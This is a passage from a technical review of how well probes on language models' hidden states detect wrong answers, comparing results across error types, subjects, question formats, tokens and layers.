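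The paper also proves, in a much simplified setting, that a predictor that generalises well will be confident wherever the association is strong, even about examples it has never seen. The proof concerns detectors based on the model's confidence and does not rule out that hidden states contain more information.

### Errors that the model repeats

Researchers can also classify errors by whether the model repeats them when asked the same question again, which requires no access to the inside of the model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's greedy answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. (Temperature sets how random the sampling is, and 0 means greedy decoding.) They called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as it, and an inconsistent error if any sample differed.

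They built two datasets for each model, one with only self-consistent errors and one with only inconsistent errors. Both had the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers, so a probe had equally much to learn from. The probe was a small neural network that read the hidden state at the last token. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, its AUC was 0.79 on self-consistent errors and 0.92 on inconsistent ones. The table gives the ranges over four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, SciQ and TriviaQA:

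| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness probe | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |

Semantic entropy's detection performance collapses almost entirely because of how this class of errors is defined. A wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample has zero entropy, and a correct answer can't have less. If the detector used the same samples that defined the class, its AUC could never exceed 0.5.

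The drop in the probe's performance is more informative, because the probe had no part in defining the classes. Its performance fell by between 0.06 and 0.14 in every comparison, but it still did far better than chance on errors that the model repeats every time. Tan and colleagues do not establish what causes these errors, but suggest common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. They also found that such errors do not become rarer in larger models, and that reading the answer with a second model improves detection.

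Orgad and colleagues had earlier used a finer division. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1 and trained probes to recognise, from the hidden states of the greedy answer, which pattern the samples would show:

| Pattern in the 30 samples | AUC over four models |
|---|---|
| Consistently correct: right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect: the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
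| Two competing answers: one right and one wrong, at similar rates | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers: more than ten different ones | 0.84–0.90 |

These AUCs are not directly comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, because each probe here separated one pattern from all the others. The probe for consistent errors therefore had to distinguish them from unstable errors as well as from correct answers. Still, the hidden states contain a clear signal that a model will vary its answers and a much weaker one that it will consistently give a wrong answer.

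A correctness probe can distinguish even some of these settled errors from right answers. When Orgad and colleagues used one to choose among the 30 samples, accuracy rose substantially on questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one.

Darshan and colleagues extend the comparison to four models and three datasets, using a detector that measures disagreement among three sampled answers. They call an error a "Ghost" if more than half of the answers agree and "Flickering" otherwise. For example, one error was a Ghost because all three answers gave Masahito Noto's sport as baseball, when the correct answer is football. The detector's AUC was 0.35 to 0.46 lower on Ghost errors than on Flickering ones.

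Darshan and colleagues warn that this gap is largely circular, so they kept the classes fixed and measured it again with two scores that did not reuse the agreement calculation. One score measured differences in wording across the full responses, and the other measured differences in meaning. The gap shrank to 0.13–0.29 for wording and 0.08–0.26 for meaning, but it stayed in the same direction in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

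Those scores still came from the same three responses that defined the classes. For one model, LLaDA, the researchers had 18 responses to each of 50 questions per dataset, so they could use half to define the classes and the other half to compute the scores. The gap in meaning was then 0.29 on TriviaQA, 0.08 on HotpotQA and 0.02 on PopQA. Fifty questions are too few to show that there is no gap on PopQA, but the evidence for the effect is weaker than the 12 consistent results suggest.

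A stricter test used only one response at a time. LLaDA and Dream, the two models that fill in masked tokens, produce a record of their confidence in each token before finalizing it. A logistic regression on this record had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.79 on Ghost errors, again lower than on Flickering errors. This is the closest the study comes to a correctness probe, since it did not train any classifier on hidden states.

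### Right and wrong answers that are equally stable

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the model's samples evidently varied on some of the questions it answered correctly. If every correct answer had been perfectly consistent, semantic entropy would have given correct answers the same score as self-consistent errors, and its AUC would have been 0.5, not 0.36. A probe that partly measures how stable an answer is would therefore be better at detecting inconsistent errors than self-consistent ones. Finding out what else the hidden states contain requires comparing stable wrong answers with stable right ones.

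Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, sampled five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and kept only the questions on which the answers largely agreed. Two existing measures of hidden-state geometry, which need no training labels, had AUCs between 0.58 and 0.76 on these questions.

They also proposed a new measure, based on the idea that a model learns a true fact from many contexts and an entrenched error from few. If so, disturbing the question slightly should affect the error more. They compute the gradient $g$, which describes how the model's loss on its own answer would respond to small changes in its last block of parameters. Then they add random noise to the numbers that represent the question, recompute the gradient as $g'$, and score the answer by

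$$S = \lVert g \rVert \,\bigl(1 - \cos(g, g')\bigr)$$

A high score means that the gradient is large and that noise easily changes its direction. The score's AUCs were between 0.70 and 0.78. It beat the best rival by more than 0.11 on SQuAD, a dataset of reading questions, but by between 0.005 and 0.03 on the other two datasets. Semantic entropy still reached AUCs of 0.58 to 0.71, so the filter had left some variation among the answers. Liew and colleagues also expect their score to flag rare true facts, since a model may have learned these from few contexts too. They did not test a trained probe.

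*Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines answers to financial questions on which the model was unanimously confident, and sorts the wrong ones by type of error. On FinQA, whose questions require calculations from company reports, computation errors made up 38 to 53% of these wrong answers. The probe's advantage over output-side signals was largest for computation errors and answers with the wrong sign, where the probe scored 0.70 to 0.81 and the output-side signals scored 0.47 to 0.61. The advantage was smaller when the model had selected the wrong figures, and the probe had no consistent advantage when the answer was off by a power of ten.

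These results count against any claim that confident errors are invisible in the hidden states, but they are compatible with the recall explanation. An arithmetic error on figures from a report involves no misleading association with a famous subject, and the intermediate steps of the calculation may leave signs of an error that one-step recall does not.

Output-side detectors appear to depend much more on stability. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) varies the prompt instead of resampling, and separates errors that persist across prompts from those that appear only on some. On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed around common misconceptions, all four output-side scores it tested had a statistically significant relation to consistency, but none had one to correctness. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted across prompts, whereas a much larger share looked random on the medical dataset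 Med-HALT. A detector of instability could therefore catch more errors on Med-HALT, even for a model that is equally accurate on both.

### Errors made despite having the knowledge

A model can answer a question wrongly even when it has the knowledge to answer correctly. To separate these errors from those caused by missing knowledge, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, asked three models each question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They took a model to have the knowledge if all six answers were correct and to lack it if none were. On TriviaQA, about two thirds of questions fell into the first group and 30% into the second.

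They then asked the model the known questions again with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be truthful, a hesitant user's request or a story with typing errors. Between 4% and 6% of the known TriviaQA answers became wrong, as did 7% to 14% of those on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from Google searches. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B first gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but gave the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and meticulously accurate.

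Simhi and colleagues checked the division by trying to correct the errors with steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal states as it runs. The vector was a difference of means, as in the simplest probe. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13 to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge and 5 to 7% of the others. This difference supports the division, but steering failed to correct most errors even when the model supposedly knew the answer.

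Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty. Methods that rely on the model's certainty missed these errors disproportionately, as expected, since the researchers selected them for high certainty. A logistic regression on hidden states performed only slightly worse on them.

A simple version of the recall explanation does not easily explain that result. The model has clearly learned about these subjects and is confident in its answer, but the probe still detects many of the errors. A model's hidden states may show signs of conflict when it has the right answer but gives another, and not when it has only the misleading association. Simhi and colleagues did not test this. They also report the share of errors caught at a particular threshold, which is not comparable to the AUCs that Cheang and colleagues report.

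### Do these divisions coincide?

It is tempting to treat associated hallucinations, self-consistent errors and Ghosts as three names for one thing. Their definitions differ considerably:

| Study | When an error belongs to the harder group |
|---|---|
| Cheang and colleagues | Blocking the subject changes the output more than it does for the average correct answer |
| Tan and colleagues | All 15 samples agree with the greedy answer |
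| Orgad and colleagues | At least 15 of 30 samples give the same wrong answer |
| Darshan and colleagues | At least two of three samples agree |

Even the definitions based on sampling disagree. Suppose a model's greedy answer is wrong and each sample repeats it with probability 0.8. Tan and colleagues would almost always call the error inconsistent, because the chance that all 15 samples repeat it is $0.8^{15}$, or 3.5%. Darshan and colleagues would usually call it a Ghost, because the chance that at least two of three samples repeat it is about 90%. With 30 samples, Orgad and colleagues would almost certainly call it consistently incorrect. These calculations ignore the different temperatures, which would change the probability of repeating the answer. The classification also depends on the rule for matching answers. When Darshan and colleagues required answers to imply each other instead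 of sharing words, between 15% and 47% of errors changed class.

The resampling check by Cheang and colleagues is the best available evidence linking association to repetition. Consistency across samples separated associated hallucinations from correct answers much less well than it separated unassociated ones, so associated errors tend to be more stable. But the AUC for associated hallucinations was 0.62, and it could not have exceeded 0.5 if all of them were perfectly repeatable. Many of them must therefore vary from sample to sample.

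A model can repeat an error without having learned much about the subject. On PopQA, Darshan and colleagues tested whether the popularity of the subject predicts which errors are Ghosts. The AUC was 0.41, so if anything the repeated errors concerned less popular subjects. This seems to conflict with the finding that associated hallucinations cluster on famous people. The baseball example suggests a way to reconcile the two findings. A model may have learned nothing about Masahito Noto and still answer "baseball" every time, because the name looks Japanese and baseball is popular in Japan. Surnames have the same effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment. It is an open question whether blocking attention to the name would lead to such an error being classified as associated.

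Other papers classify errors in ways that overlap with these categories. *DECK* (2026) treats token probability and agreement between samples as separate dimensions, because a model can give the same answer every time while assigning its tokens low probability. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear when the question is rephrased from those that recur under any phrasing. The first group resembles the errors that Simhi and colleagues induced with new introductions. However, a model could still repeat such an error in every sample if the phrasing stayed the same.

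The class of an error depends on the model as well as the question. Darshan and colleagues compared 347 questions that both LLaDA and Dream got wrong. On 181 of them, LLaDA produced a Ghost and Dream a Flickering error, while the reverse happened on only 17. Asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. The errors that Simhi and colleagues found models making despite knowing the answer were also specific to each model. For any two models, both made such errors on only 9 to 16% of the questions where at least one did. A researcher therefore cannot label benchmark questions as hard or easy for probes once and reuse the labels for every model.

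The missing experiment would apply the attention test and the resampling test to the same answers and report one probe's AUC for each combination of results. Two combinations would be especially useful for telling whether the probe detects recall or stability. A probe that detects recall should catch a repeated guess about an obscure subject but miss an associated error that changes from sample to sample. A probe that detects stability should do the reverse.

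## How does detection vary with subject and question format?

A probe's AUC can change by 0.2 or more when the same researchers apply the same method to a different subject. Some of this change comes from differences in the kinds of error models make in each subject. AUC also depends on how much a question's wording reveals about its difficulty, and on whether the format lets a model answer correctly by luck. A probe usually does worse on a subject it was not trained on, so a fair comparison requires training and testing each probe on the same kind of question.

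### One method, several subjects

Orgad and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind. They trained a separate logistic regression on each dataset to predict whether an instruction-tuned Llama model with eight billion parameters had answered correctly. The datasets included TriviaQA, questions about films, maths problems, sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to (Winobias), and film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB).

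| Dataset | AUC at the end of the question | AUC at the last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Films | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Maths | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Probe AUC is lowest on maths before the model answers and almost the highest on maths afterwards, while on trivia it rises by only 0.06. This is probably because a model either has or lacks a fact by the time it has read the question, whereas calculation errors happen later, while it is working out the answer.

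*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports a similarly high figure for maths, an AUC of 0.955 for a logistic regression on hidden states from Qwen2.5-3B's written solutions to 100 competition problems. Probes trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, reached only 0.63 to 0.69. The maths sample is small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 0.25.

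### When the question gives the difficulty away

*HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 3.5 4B on medical questions and logic puzzles. The medical questions came from MedQA, which has clinical questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA, which has questions from medical entrance exams. The logic puzzles covered sixteen types of reasoning task from BIG-Bench Hard, such as working out who holds which object after a series of swaps. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the label recorded whether the model chose the right letter.

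Alkiek and colleagues also trained a separate text classifier to predict from the question alone whether Qwen would answer correctly. This baseline had an AUC of 0.74 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.53 on MedQA. They conclude that a puzzle's difficulty can be judged from its text, while the difficulty of a medical question depends on whether the particular model knows the fact.

Their main probe results come from a model that they fine-tuned to make its hidden states predict correctness. They also give figures for the unmodified model, which are easier to compare with other studies. These come from a single run, with the model's extended reasoning switched off or on:

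| Dataset and mode | Question text only | Probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, reasoning off | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| MedQA, reasoning on | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning off | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| MedMCQA, reasoning on | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning off | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning on | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

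The probes have higher AUCs on the puzzles, but the hidden states contribute less there. With reasoning off, the probe after the answer beats the text classifier by 0.04 on BIG-Bench Hard and by 0.18 on MedQA. This comparison suggests that the model's hidden states don't represent its errors better in logic than in medicine, despite the higher AUCs.

The text classifier may simply recognise the type of puzzle. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured the accuracy of two older models on fifteen of the same sixteen types. When Llama 3.1 8B had to answer immediately, it got 78% right on puzzles about the timing of events but 16% on puzzles that involve tracking five or seven swapped objects. A score that gave every puzzle the average accuracy for its type would have an AUC of about 0.72 on Llama's results,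 although it could not tell apart any two puzzles of the same type. For Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoning step by step, the AUC would be about 0.69. Both values are close to what the text classifier achieved for Qwen 3.5 4B.

Alkiek and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other fine-tuned models, Gemma 4 and Cogito. Before the answer, the AUC on MedQA was 0.61 for both models, but on BIG-Bench Hard it was 0.88 for Gemma and 0.75 for Cogito. The difference between subjects is therefore not limited to one model.

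### Mathematics and code before the answer

The same baseline problem affects in-advance probes for code. Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their linear probes with a classifier that uses only the prompt's word frequencies. The code tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, and the maths results are averages over three datasets.

| Model and subject | Problems solved | Linear probe | Word frequencies |
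|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | 72% | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning, maths | 87% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, much reasoning, maths | 92% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, code | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, code | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, little reasoning, code | 77% | 0.71 | 0.66 |

The rows use different labels, but scores can still be compared within a row. For Qwen2.5-Math, a problem counts as solved if a single greedy answer is right, and for GPT-OSS on maths, if the most common of five answers is right. For code, one of five programs has to pass the tests. The small maths model's hidden states add 0.20 to the score from the words alone, whereas most of the 0.91 for code can be reached without using hidden states. For the DeepSeek model, counting words works slightly better than the probe.

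Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Signals in LLM Hidden States*, tried to remove one clue in the text, the length of the prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote programs for 444 LiveCodeBench tasks, and the label recorded whether its first attempt passed the tests. A logistic regression on the hidden state at the last prompt token had an AUC of 0.931. Length alone had 0.754. Di Cicco then fitted a straight line for each of the hidden state's 2,560 entries,

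$$\tilde{h}_d = h_d - (a_d + b_d L),$$

where $L$ is the prompt's length in tokens and $a_d$ and $b_d$ are estimated on the training tasks. A probe trained on the remainders $\tilde{h}_d$ still had an AUC of 0.911.

Di Cicco cut programs off after 768 tokens, and only 15.8% of first attempts passed. At least 138 of the 374 failures had hit that limit, so the probe may have done well partly by predicting which programs would be cut off.

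The signal that remains after the subtraction may not reflect self-knowledge, because prompts of equal length can still contain words that indicate a hard task. Word frequencies alone reached 0.86 for a weak coding model on the same benchmark.

### Tool calls by type of error

A tool call is an instruction that a model writes to run other software, such as the name of a function and the values to pass to it. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, had 18 models write calls for 750 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. An automatic checker labelled each call as correct or as one of six kinds of error:

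- a syntax error, so that software cannot read the call;
- an argument of the wrong type, such as text in place of a number;
- an invented tool or parameter name;
- a call when none was needed;
- a missing parameter;
- a plausible argument of the right type but with the wrong value.

The last kind is the most worrying in practice because the call runs without complaint.

After excluding models that made errors on at least 20% of tasks, Yeats and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the hidden state at the last token of the call. For most models the AUC was above 0.80 at most layers. But a probe could get a high AUC just by recognizing the programming language, because the tasks come in three languages of very unequal difficulty. Qwen3-8B made 25 errors on 600 Python tasks but 59 on 150 Java and JavaScript tasks, so a score that only identified Python would have an AUC of 0.78 for this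 model. The test sets are also small, with about 25 of Qwen3-8B's 84 errors in its test set.

A second experiment avoids both problems. It uses 35,781 Python tasks from another collection, Glaive, and five models of about eight billion parameters. The AUCs were between 0.92 and 0.98 both for probes trained and tested on all errors and for those trained and tested only on wrong values, which did slightly worse. For most of the models, wrong values were the most common error (72% of Qwen3-8B's errors), so the AUC for all errors mostly reflects them. The other kinds of error may therefore be easier to detect than the small gap suggests.

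The mix of errors could also explain why Yeats and colleagues report AUCs of 0.90 to 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes 3, which other developers trained for tool use from the same base model. On the leaderboard tasks, 79% of Llama's errors were arguments of the wrong type, compared with 31% of Hermes 3's, which would make Llama's errors easier to detect overall if wrong types are easy to detect. Yeats and colleagues interpret the difference in AUC as a sign that probes work better on models with general instruction training.

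### Do probes work best where models do well?

The results of Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that probes detect a model's errors less well when the model is better at the subject. On LiveCodeBench, the AUC fell from 0.91 for a model that solved 14% of the problems to 0.69 for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting, which solved 79%. On maths, more reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy but lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.64.

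The maths figures are weak evidence by themselves because one of the three datasets in the average, the 2025 AIME competition, has only 30 problems. GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting got 28 of them right, so a third of the average depends on two errors. The decline also appears in a larger set of 2,975 competition problems, where the rank correlation between the probe's prediction and the model's success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning increased.

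Mehrafarin and Konstas tested a probe on 25 reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They let each model reason step by step and stored the hidden state at every token. They then copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state by whether that run gave the right answer. The probe therefore predicts whether a state from the reasoning can produce a correct answer, not whether the model's own answer is correct.

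The average AUC was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Neither model's AUCs correlated significantly with its accuracy on the tasks, with or without reasoning. Llama got only 0.4% of the multi-step arithmetic problems right when it had to answer immediately, but the AUC there was 0.88. With only 25 tasks, however, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation. The largest correlation observed was 0.31, and the data are compatible with a true value of about 0.6.

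Yeats and colleagues also found almost no relationship between accuracy and AUC among nine tool-calling models with about eight billion parameters each ($R^2 = 0.005$). All nine were between 84% and 89% accurate, so a relationship would have been hard to detect. Overall, there is no good evidence that probes work best where models are most accurate, and for in-advance probes on maths and code the reverse looks more likely.

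### The cost of lucky guesses

Multiple-choice questions limit the AUC however good the probe is. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, and a probe perfectly distinguishes the two, giving known answers a score of 1 and guesses a score of 0.

On open questions, a random guess is practically never right. All correct answers are known ones and all wrong answers are guesses, so the AUC is 1. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right. These lucky guesses count as correct answers, but the probe gives them the same score as the wrong answers, so each pair they form is a tie. If $L$ is the share of correct answers that are lucky,

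$$\text{AUC} = (1 - L) \times 1 + L \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1 - \tfrac{L}{2}.$$

For 100 questions:

| Format | Known | Lucky guesses | Wrong guesses | $L$ | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Four options | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Two options | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions limit how well any probe can detect errors, because nothing in the model distinguishes a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used only open questions for this reason. The limit is lower when the model knows fewer of the answers. With four options and random guessing on the rest, the highest possible AUROC is 0.99 for a model that knows 90% of the answers and 0.75 for one that knows 20%.

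Real models seldom guess blindly. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) points out that a model can pick the right option because it is the least implausible one. If the model in the example could always rule out two of the four options, its guesses would be right half the time and the limit would fall to 0.83. The paper proposes pooling the options of several questions. Pooling five four-option questions gives each question 20 candidate answers and raises the limit for blind guessing to 0.98.

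One can also calculate the limit from a model's accuracy $a$ on questions with $k$ options, assuming that every error is a blind guess:

$$\text{AUC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{2(k-1)\,a}$$

Qwen 3.5 4B, before fine-tuning and with reasoning off, answered 78.6% of MedQA questions and 63.0% of MedMCQA questions correctly. With four options per question, lucky guesses would limit a probe's AUC to 0.95 and 0.90, respectively. The in-advance probes had AUCs of only 0.59 and 0.61, so lucky guesses explain very little of their weakness. The same is true on ARC-Challenge, where guessing could limit the AUC to 0.69 only if the model's accuracy were about 35%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing every time.

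The limit does not apply to errors that have a systematic cause. In Winobias, the model chooses between only two candidates for each pronoun, but the sentences test for gender stereotypes, and a model that follows a stereotype is not guessing at random. A probe could learn to recognise when this happens, which may partly explain why Orgad and colleagues got an AUC of 0.93 on Winobias.

Mehrafarin and Konstas provide some indirect evidence on format. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the average AUC was 0.70 on the six tasks with yes-or-no or true-or-false answers and 0.83 on the other nineteen. On the two-way tasks, 46% of the copied states led to a right answer, about what chance would produce. Llama's average AUC was nearly the same on both groups of tasks (0.83 and 0.84). Only 23% of its copied states led to a right answer on the two-way tasks, so chance probably played a smaller part.

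A direct test would use the same questions in open and multiple-choice formats. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) covers both formats within one subject, cybersecurity, but it also labels errors differently in each. An open answer counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that does not exist, while a multiple-choice answer counts as an error whenever it differs from the reference.

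### Mixing subjects and formats

Many test sets combine subjects and formats, and the mixture can raise or lower the AUC. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, pooled 10,000 questions from six benchmarks. Two thirds of the questions were yes-or-no, and a language model labelled the answers. For seven of the eight models tested, a small neural network that read the last token of the question, before the model answered, had an AUC between 0.90 and 0.93.

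Another of their probes used only the output of the image encoder, which has not yet received the question. Its AUC was 0.69 on average and 0.79 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without the question, this probe must be detecting kinds of image that come with hard questions. The other probes may succeed partly for the same reason.

Mixing subjects has the opposite effect in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025). The paper examines statistics computed from a model's internal states without training labels, so these are not correctness probes. Llama 3.1 8B read prepared answers about multiplication, the dates of historical events and how many times a word appears in a list. For example, one correct answer was "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", and the wrong versions had a different number.

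One statistic, the hidden score, puts the hidden states of an answer's $m$ tokens at one layer into a matrix $H$ and measures how widely they spread:

$$\text{HS}(H) = \frac{1}{m} \log \det\left(H H^{\top}\right)$$

Another, the attention score, measures how much each token attends to itself. These are the AUCs for the largest errors, each at the layer where it was highest:

| Subject | Hidden score | Attention score |
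|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| History | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Counting | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| All three together | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Choosing the best layer on the test data makes all of these results somewhat optimistic. The results fall in the last row because the typical value of each statistic differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so a correct answer about history can easily look worse than a wrong answer to a multiplication problem.

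To correct for this, Yeats and colleagues changed the number in each answer by −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5, recomputed the statistic each time, and measured how many standard deviations the original statistic lay from the average of the six. For the smallest errors, across all subjects combined, the AUC of the hidden score rose from 0.56 to 0.96. The test favors the method, because if an answer is wrong by 1, 2 or 5, the correct answer is among the six alternatives.

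## How much depends on where the probe reads and how it is built?

Two studies that probe the same model on the same questions can report very different AUCs if they differ in which token and layer the probe reads, what kind of classifier it uses or how many examples it is trained on. The choice of token alone can change the AUC by almost 0.2.

### Which token?

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues had models answer at any length and trained separate linear probes at several tokens, choosing the layer for each token on validation data. They were most interested in the tokens that state the answer itself, which they defined as those whose alteration would change whether the answer is correct, whatever text follows. To find these tokens they used a prompted language model. The AUCs for Mistral-7B-Instruct were:

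| Token the probe reads | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token the model generates | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On TriviaQA, the probe does worse at the end of the response than before the model has answered. The last token can draw on everything before it, but its hidden state mainly serves to predict what comes next, and by then the model may be writing about something else. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, applying the probe at the answer instead of the last generated token raised the AUC by 0.13 on maths but only 0.02 on TriviaQA.

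Part of the gain does not depend on hidden states. On TriviaQA, a simple score taken from the model's output, the lowest logit (the raw number behind a token's probability), also detected errors better when it covered only the answer tokens, improving from 0.63 to 0.75.

Later work confirms that the end of a response can be a bad place to read. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, argue that finding the exact answer is impractical in use because it requires a reference answer or a second model. They instead read the last token of the first sentence, which a few rules about full stops can locate. They trained small neural networks on five question-answering datasets, with prompts that mostly asked for brief answers and a limit of 30 tokens. Reading at the end of the first sentence raised the average AUC from 0.725 to 0.875 for Llama 3.1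 8B Instruct, but only from 0.853 to 0.869 for Mistral 7B Instruct.

Errors look much harder to detect in Llama than in Mistral when the probe reads the last token, but about equally hard when it reads the first sentence. The difference arises because Mistral usually stops after one sentence, whereas Llama often continues until it reaches the length limit. When asked in which corner of Missouri a radio station is located, Llama answered "The Ozark Mountains" and then repeated the location until the software cut it off. Comparing models at the last token can therefore end up measuring how much text they produce after the answer instead of how detectable their errors are.

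This also qualifies the 2024 result from Orgad and colleagues. In the newer experiment, Mistral's AUC on TriviaQA was 0.85 at the last token, as high as theirs at the exact answer. The version of Mistral and the type of classifier differed too, but short answers leave less text between the two positions.

Neither rule helps much when no single token or sentence states the answer, as in a long derivation. One alternative is to create a place for the probe to read. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) interrupted models partway through maths problems and had them write a question about their own reasoning. A probe that read the final-layer states from both before and after this question predicted success better than a probe that read only one of them.

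### Which layer?

Correctness probes perform poorly when they read early layers. In all six models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the AUC of an in-advance probe was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network. Answer probes show a similar pattern. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a broad plateau in the upper-middle layers of two Qwen3 models. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), which examines the values that models pass to software tools, finds that the best layer is about two thirds of the way up the network.

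The AUC often falls again in the last layers, perhaps because they specialise in choosing the next token. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, compared probes at different layers of three models with seven to eight billion parameters, using three datasets. Logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.918 at the last layer, 0.941 at the middle layer and 0.952 at the best layer. Papers that use a last-layer probe as a baseline may therefore understate how well probes can perform.

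Researchers disagree about how the best layer to probe shifts as models grow. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, report that it moves earlier, while *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* cites previous work in which it moved deeper. The trend in *The Confidence Manifold* depends on three old GPT-2 models, in which the final layer is best. In the paper's eight newer models, which have one to 14 billion parameters, the best layer is between 46% and 75% of the way through the model, with no clear relation to size.

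When several layers perform almost equally well, which one scores highest means little. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* compares the top eight layers of a 36-layer model, whose cross-validated AUCs all lie between 0.873 and 0.878. Over 50 random splits of the data, each of the eight came out best at least twice.

Layer choice matters more when the probe is tested on a new kind of question. For Llama 3.3 70B, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used trivia questions to choose layer 76 of 80. On simple arithmetic, the trivia-trained probe had an AUC of 0.835 at that layer and 0.979 at layer 32. But they needed labelled arithmetic questions to find out that layer 32 was better.

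### Choosing the best layer on the test data

That last figure also illustrates a common source of bias. If researchers try every layer on the test set and report the highest AUC, they partly select for luck. Suppose all $K$ layers have the same true AUC, each measured AUC has a standard error of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two layers have a correlation of $\rho$. If the errors are roughly normal, the highest measured AUC exceeds the true one by an average of

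$$\sigma \sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_K,$$

where $m_K$ is the average of the largest of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 32 layers, $m_K$ is about 2.07. With a standard error of 0.02, the excess is 0.04 if the errors are independent and 0.013 if their correlation is 0.9. The correlation is usually high, because all the layers are tested on the same answers. The bias is therefore modest for large test sets, but it grows in proportion to the standard error.

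*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much choosing the layer on test data inflates scores in models of brain recordings. Choosing it on validation data instead lowered the peak score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed to beat the model's output turned out to be worse. For language models, Lee and colleagues put this inflation at no more than 0.010, with 4,000 to 20,000 examples per dataset.

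The remedy is to choose the layer on data not used for the final score, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did. When there is too little data to set some aside, nested cross-validation also keeps the choice separate from the score. An inner round of cross-validation within each training set picks the layer, and the outer test set is used only once, for scoring. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) repeatedly chooses the layer on four fifths of the evaluation problems and scores it on the remaining fifth.

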